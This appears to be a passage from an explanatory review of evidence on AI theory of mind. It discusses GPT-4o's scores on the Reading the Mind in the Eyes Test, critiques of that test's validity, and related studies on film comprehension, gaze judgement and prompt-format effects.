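Most tests of theory of mind ask what someone in a story or scene believes or intends. The RMET asks people to match a face to a word, often an emotional one, so it may test emotion recognition instead. Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind Is Not Theory of Emotion*, tried to separate the two using alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions. Many autistic people have alexithymia, and it often comes with difficulty in recognising other people's emotions. If the RMET measures theory of mind, autistic people should score lower than non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia.

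The volunteers also took the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC), a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party, with 45 multiple-choice questions about what the characters think, feel and intend. The table gives average scores, with the same volunteers grouped in two ways.

| | RMET (out of 36) | MASC (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| Not autistic | 26.7 | 35.7 |
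| Severe alexithymia | 24.7 | 34.7 |
| No severe alexithymia | 27.4 | 33.2 |

Autism was associated with lower scores on the film (the MASC) but not on the RMET, while alexithymia was associated with lower scores on the RMET but not on the film. Oakley and colleagues concluded that the RMET measures emotion recognition. The study had only 42 volunteers, about a third of them with severe alexithymia, and the results were less clear in a follow-up analysis that used questionnaire scores for autistic traits instead of a diagnosis. Those traits predicted MASC scores only after the researchers removed the questions about feelings.

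Oakley and colleagues argue that people can be poor at recognising emotions without being poor at other theory-of-mind tasks, and vice versa. Young adults with conduct disorder, for example, tend to recognise emotions poorly but do about as well as others on different theory-of-mind tests, and some research on dementia has found the opposite pattern. Even if recognising emotions counts as part of theory of mind, because emotions are mental states, a high score on that part is weak evidence about the rest, such as tracking a false belief. The question to GPT-4o asked what "emotion" the eyes show, which also fits the narrower reading that the test measures emotion recognition.

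Vocabulary matters too. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, built a short form of the RMET and found that scores on it were strongly related to vocabulary and only moderately to emotion perception. A language model should have an advantage on a test that rewards knowing words like "aghast". But vocabulary probably isn't the main reason for GPT-4o's lead, because the lead was about as large on the MRMET, which uses much easier words.

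Other critics doubt that an RMET score measures a single ability. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) analysed nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each. If one ability lay behind the answers, a one-factor statistical model should reproduce the correlations between people's answers to different items, but it fit none of the datasets well. A model with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral items did no better. Higgins and colleagues also describe an earlier review of 1,461 studies that used the RMET. Only 37 percent of those studies reported any of the six kinds of validity evidence that the reviewers looked for.

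Some researchers defend the test. *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy* describes it as a test of "emotional recognition requiring theory of mind" and cites internal consistency figures of 0.70 and 0.77, which most researchers would accept. Murphy and Hall argued in 2024 that the review had confused poor reporting with poor validity, and that RMET scores are generally valid for assessing emotion recognition. This defence supports the claim that GPT-4o is good at labelling expressions, but gives much weaker support to the larger claim about theory of mind.

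High scores also depend heavily on the answer options. Young describes a study in which people saw the RMET photographs without any words and had to supply their own. Fewer than 10 percent of their answers were close in meaning to the official one, and only about 40 percent matched it in being positive or negative. GPT-4o always chose from four options, which an assistant in conversation would not have, so its test score may be a poor guide to how it would describe a face unaided.

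People can also agree about a face when nobody knows what its owner feels. *The non-human animal reading the mind in the eyes test (NARMET)* describes a version of the RMET made with photographs of cats' eyes. It was about as difficult as the original, and people's answers showed high agreement. People evidently share conventions about which look goes with which word. GPT-4o could have learned those conventions from captioned pictures and scored well on the RMET without any insight into what the people pictured felt. The MRMET, with its actor-based answers, is less open to this objection.

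### Does the test measure the same thing in a model?

A test that is sound for people can still mislead when a machine takes it. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind to two meanings of "having" it. It can mean giving the same answers as people, or reaching those answers through the same computation. A person who sees A and infers the mental state M applies some function f, so that f(A) = M. A model may return the same M for every A on a test while using a completely different function.

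Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, that counts as a sign of self-recognition. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view would pass without recognising itself. The test could still be good for children, because they aren't programmed to respond that way.

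By this standard, the upright scores are evidence only about GPT-4o's answers. The error analysis is better evidence of how it reaches them, since respondents who work in the same way should tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-4o's errors resembled people's on upright faces and much less so on inverted ones, but two different methods can also produce similar errors if the same pictures are ambiguous under both.

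It is also unclear what computation people use on this task. Hu and colleagues mention proposals that people may apply a theory of how mental states cause behaviour, simulate the other person's decisions, or link visible features directly to mental states. The last seems plausible for a photograph of a pair of eyes with no story attached. If people do the RMET this way, GPT-4o could match their computation exactly without having anything like a theory of other minds.

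The same paper warns that a model can fail a test item for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. For example, the item may also require the model to remember a long text or understand that a bag is transparent. Turning a photograph upside down adds a similar demand, so GPT-4o's poor scores on inverted faces are weak evidence that it lacks social understanding. The evidence from its good scores on upright faces that it understands people the way humans do is also weak.

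### Does GPT-4o have a consistent theory of other minds?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested the computation more directly. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and this model need not resemble the human one. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should also be abstract enough to work in different settings, and consistent, so that its predictions of actions fit its inferences about the mental states behind them.

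The experiments used only text. In one scenario, a character stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character cannot see inside them but has beliefs about their contents, and likes apples, oranges or both. The researchers described all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents to GPT-4o and asked which container the character would open. They then compared its answers with those of several simple rule-based models.

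GPT-4o agreed most with the rule-based model that combined beliefs, desires and costs, which suggests some coherence. But the scenario is easy, because "box" is the right answer 85 percent of the time. Walking to the basket makes sense only when the character expects the box to hold nothing but the disliked fruit and the basket to hold something better. GPT-4o was still doing more than repeating the common answer, since it agreed less with a rule that always chose the box.

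The researchers then tested the same logic in a different setting. The containers became two films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruits became the genres action and romance. A general theory should give matching predictions in both settings, but the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions was only 0.48. When the researchers asked it to infer mental states from actions, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

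To test consistency, they calculated what GPT-4o should infer about a mental state if it used its own predictions of behaviour. They used Bayes' rule in this form:

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n stands for the other mental states already known. GPT-4o's inferences did not match the calculated ones well. It also fell short on the researchers' more lenient test, which was only whether the inferred mental state, fed back into GPT-4o, would make it predict the original action.

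These results are evidence against a single, general theory of mind in GPT-4o, but the standard was strict, because Muchovej and colleagues expected perfect or near-perfect scores and did not use human performance as the benchmark. The time or effort required also differs between the settings, since a reasonable person might walk 50 steps for an orange and still refuse to wait an hour and a half for a film. That difference could lower the correlation for predicted actions, though it seems unlikely to explain one as low as 0.18 for desires. Failure to reach a near-perfect score also does not establish the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated".

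None of this conflicts with a high RMET score. The RMET doesn't require tracking beliefs or predicting actions, so an AI can do well on it without the causal model that Muchovej and colleagues were looking for.

### Do the results carry over to films and social scenes?

The MASC, the film that Oakley and colleagues used, is a better guide to everyday social understanding because it includes speech, tone of voice, movement and a plot. In *The next frontier in mindreading*, Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) uploaded the film to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked the 45 questions. The model scored between 36 and 40 in six runs, averaging 38.5, compared with 33.2 for 1,230 American students. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, Gemini's average would beat roughly four in five of them. Its lead is smaller over the 23 non-autistic adults in Oakley and colleagues' study, who averaged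 35.7.

Memorisation is less of a worry here than with the RMET, because researchers can get the MASC only under licence and Gemini could not name the test or reproduce its questions. But the result is weak evidence about how well Gemini reads faces, because much of what the characters think comes out in the dialogue and the researchers did not compare the full film with a transcript alone. Their significance test also treated six runs of one model as six people. Gemini's errors were divided somewhat differently from the students'. Reading too little into a situation accounted for 46 percent of Gemini's errors and 35 percent of the students', while reading too much into it accounted for 41 and 47 percent.

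An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4V, did well at describing social scenes. Dolan (2025), in *AI vision*, reports on a study in *Imaging Neuroscience* by Santavirta, Wu, Suominen and Nummenmaa. The researchers had GPT-4V rate 468 stills and 234 short clips from Hollywood films for 138 social features, from "laughing" to "empathetic". For each clip, it received eight frames and the dialogue. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average human ratings. They were closer to the human consensus than a single person's ratings for 95 percent of the features in stills and 85 percent in clips, but slightly further from it than the average of five people's ratings.

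The researchers also used the ratings to map which brain areas responded to social content in 97 people who had watched film clips in a scanner. The maps based on GPT-4V's ratings correlated at 0.95 with those based on human ratings. This makes GPT-4V useful for labelling research material, but it isn't evidence that the model works like a brain, since any source of similar ratings would produce similar maps.

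GPT-4o does far worse when it has to work out where someone is looking. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a person at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects, and asked which object it was. They used the same version of GPT-4o as Strachan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the person turned their head naturally. The human participants saw only the pilot photographs, which were about as hard as the main set.

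| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pilot photographs | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| GPT-4o, pilot photographs | 58 | 43 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, main photographs | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2, main photographs | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

In other photographs the person kept their head still and moved only their eyes. The models' answers mostly followed the direction of the head. GPT-4o's answers shifted a little with the eyes, while GPT-5.2 showed no reliable sign of using them. Low image resolution does not explain this result, because people could do the task with the same images and sharper ones did not help GPT-5.2.

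This result seems to conflict with the title *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, although the tasks differ. In the RMET, the eyes and brows fill the picture, and the shape of the brows and lids may be enough to choose a word. Judging gaze depends on the position of a small iris in a much larger scene. But what people look at is one of the best clues to what they want and what they have noticed, and a system that misses it will misread many ordinary situations.

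### How much depends on the way the question is put?

On another test of facial emotion, GPT-4o did no better than chance. The test consists of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) rescored the published answers on the five emotions that the experts agreed on most. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they match only by chance. Kappa was 0.468 between two experts and 0.008 between GPT-4o and an expert.

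The instructions probably explain much of this. They required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to make up the other 22. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 under the same instructions and 0.432 under instructions that did not fix the number. Hallmen and colleagues did not retest GPT-4o, but they tested eleven smaller models with openly available weights. These models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out a list of ratings, and 0.553 when the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and used the probability that the model gave to "yes". On real photographs of posed expressions, the gain was small and varied between models.

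So one model can score higher than people on one test of facial emotion and no better than chance on another. The RMET format suits GPT-4o well, with one face, one question and four words to choose from. A different procedure could make the same skill look much weaker or stronger.

Acting on a reading of someone's mind is a further skill. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, put two simulated agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent knew which one and had to help or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most of the eleven vision-language models could not produce nonverbal signals that pointed consistently in one direction. When the signals were usable, the receiving agent tended not to act on them. A system with a purpose-built module for representing beliefs succeeded, so the task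 was possible. All eleven models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the study did not include GPT-4o or any other closed model.

### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and its RMET and MRMET results date from August 2024 to February 2025. There appear to be no published scores on either test for models released in 2025 or 2026, and no repeat of the inversion experiment on them. OwnYourAI's *Evaluation of cross-ethnic emotion recognition capabilities in multimodal large language models* summarises a study that tested ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all released before 2025, on White, Black and Korean versions of the RMET. GPT-4o again scored above the human average. Its accuracy was consistent across the three versions, whereas on the MRMET it did better with White faces.

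The gaze experiment comes closest to comparing model generations directly, and in it GPT-5.2, from 2025, did about as well as GPT-4o. OpenAI has released newer models since then, and models may have improved at reading expressions even if they haven't at reading gaze.

There is even less evidence to support the hope that such systems could help with mental health assessment. Neither test used photographs of patients. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* (2026) describes a test of newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on written conversations. The models misread emotions most often when the user had a mental health condition. Pareto sells AI evaluation services and the test involves no faces, but the finding is relevant because an assessment tool would have to recognise emotions accurately in people with such conditions.
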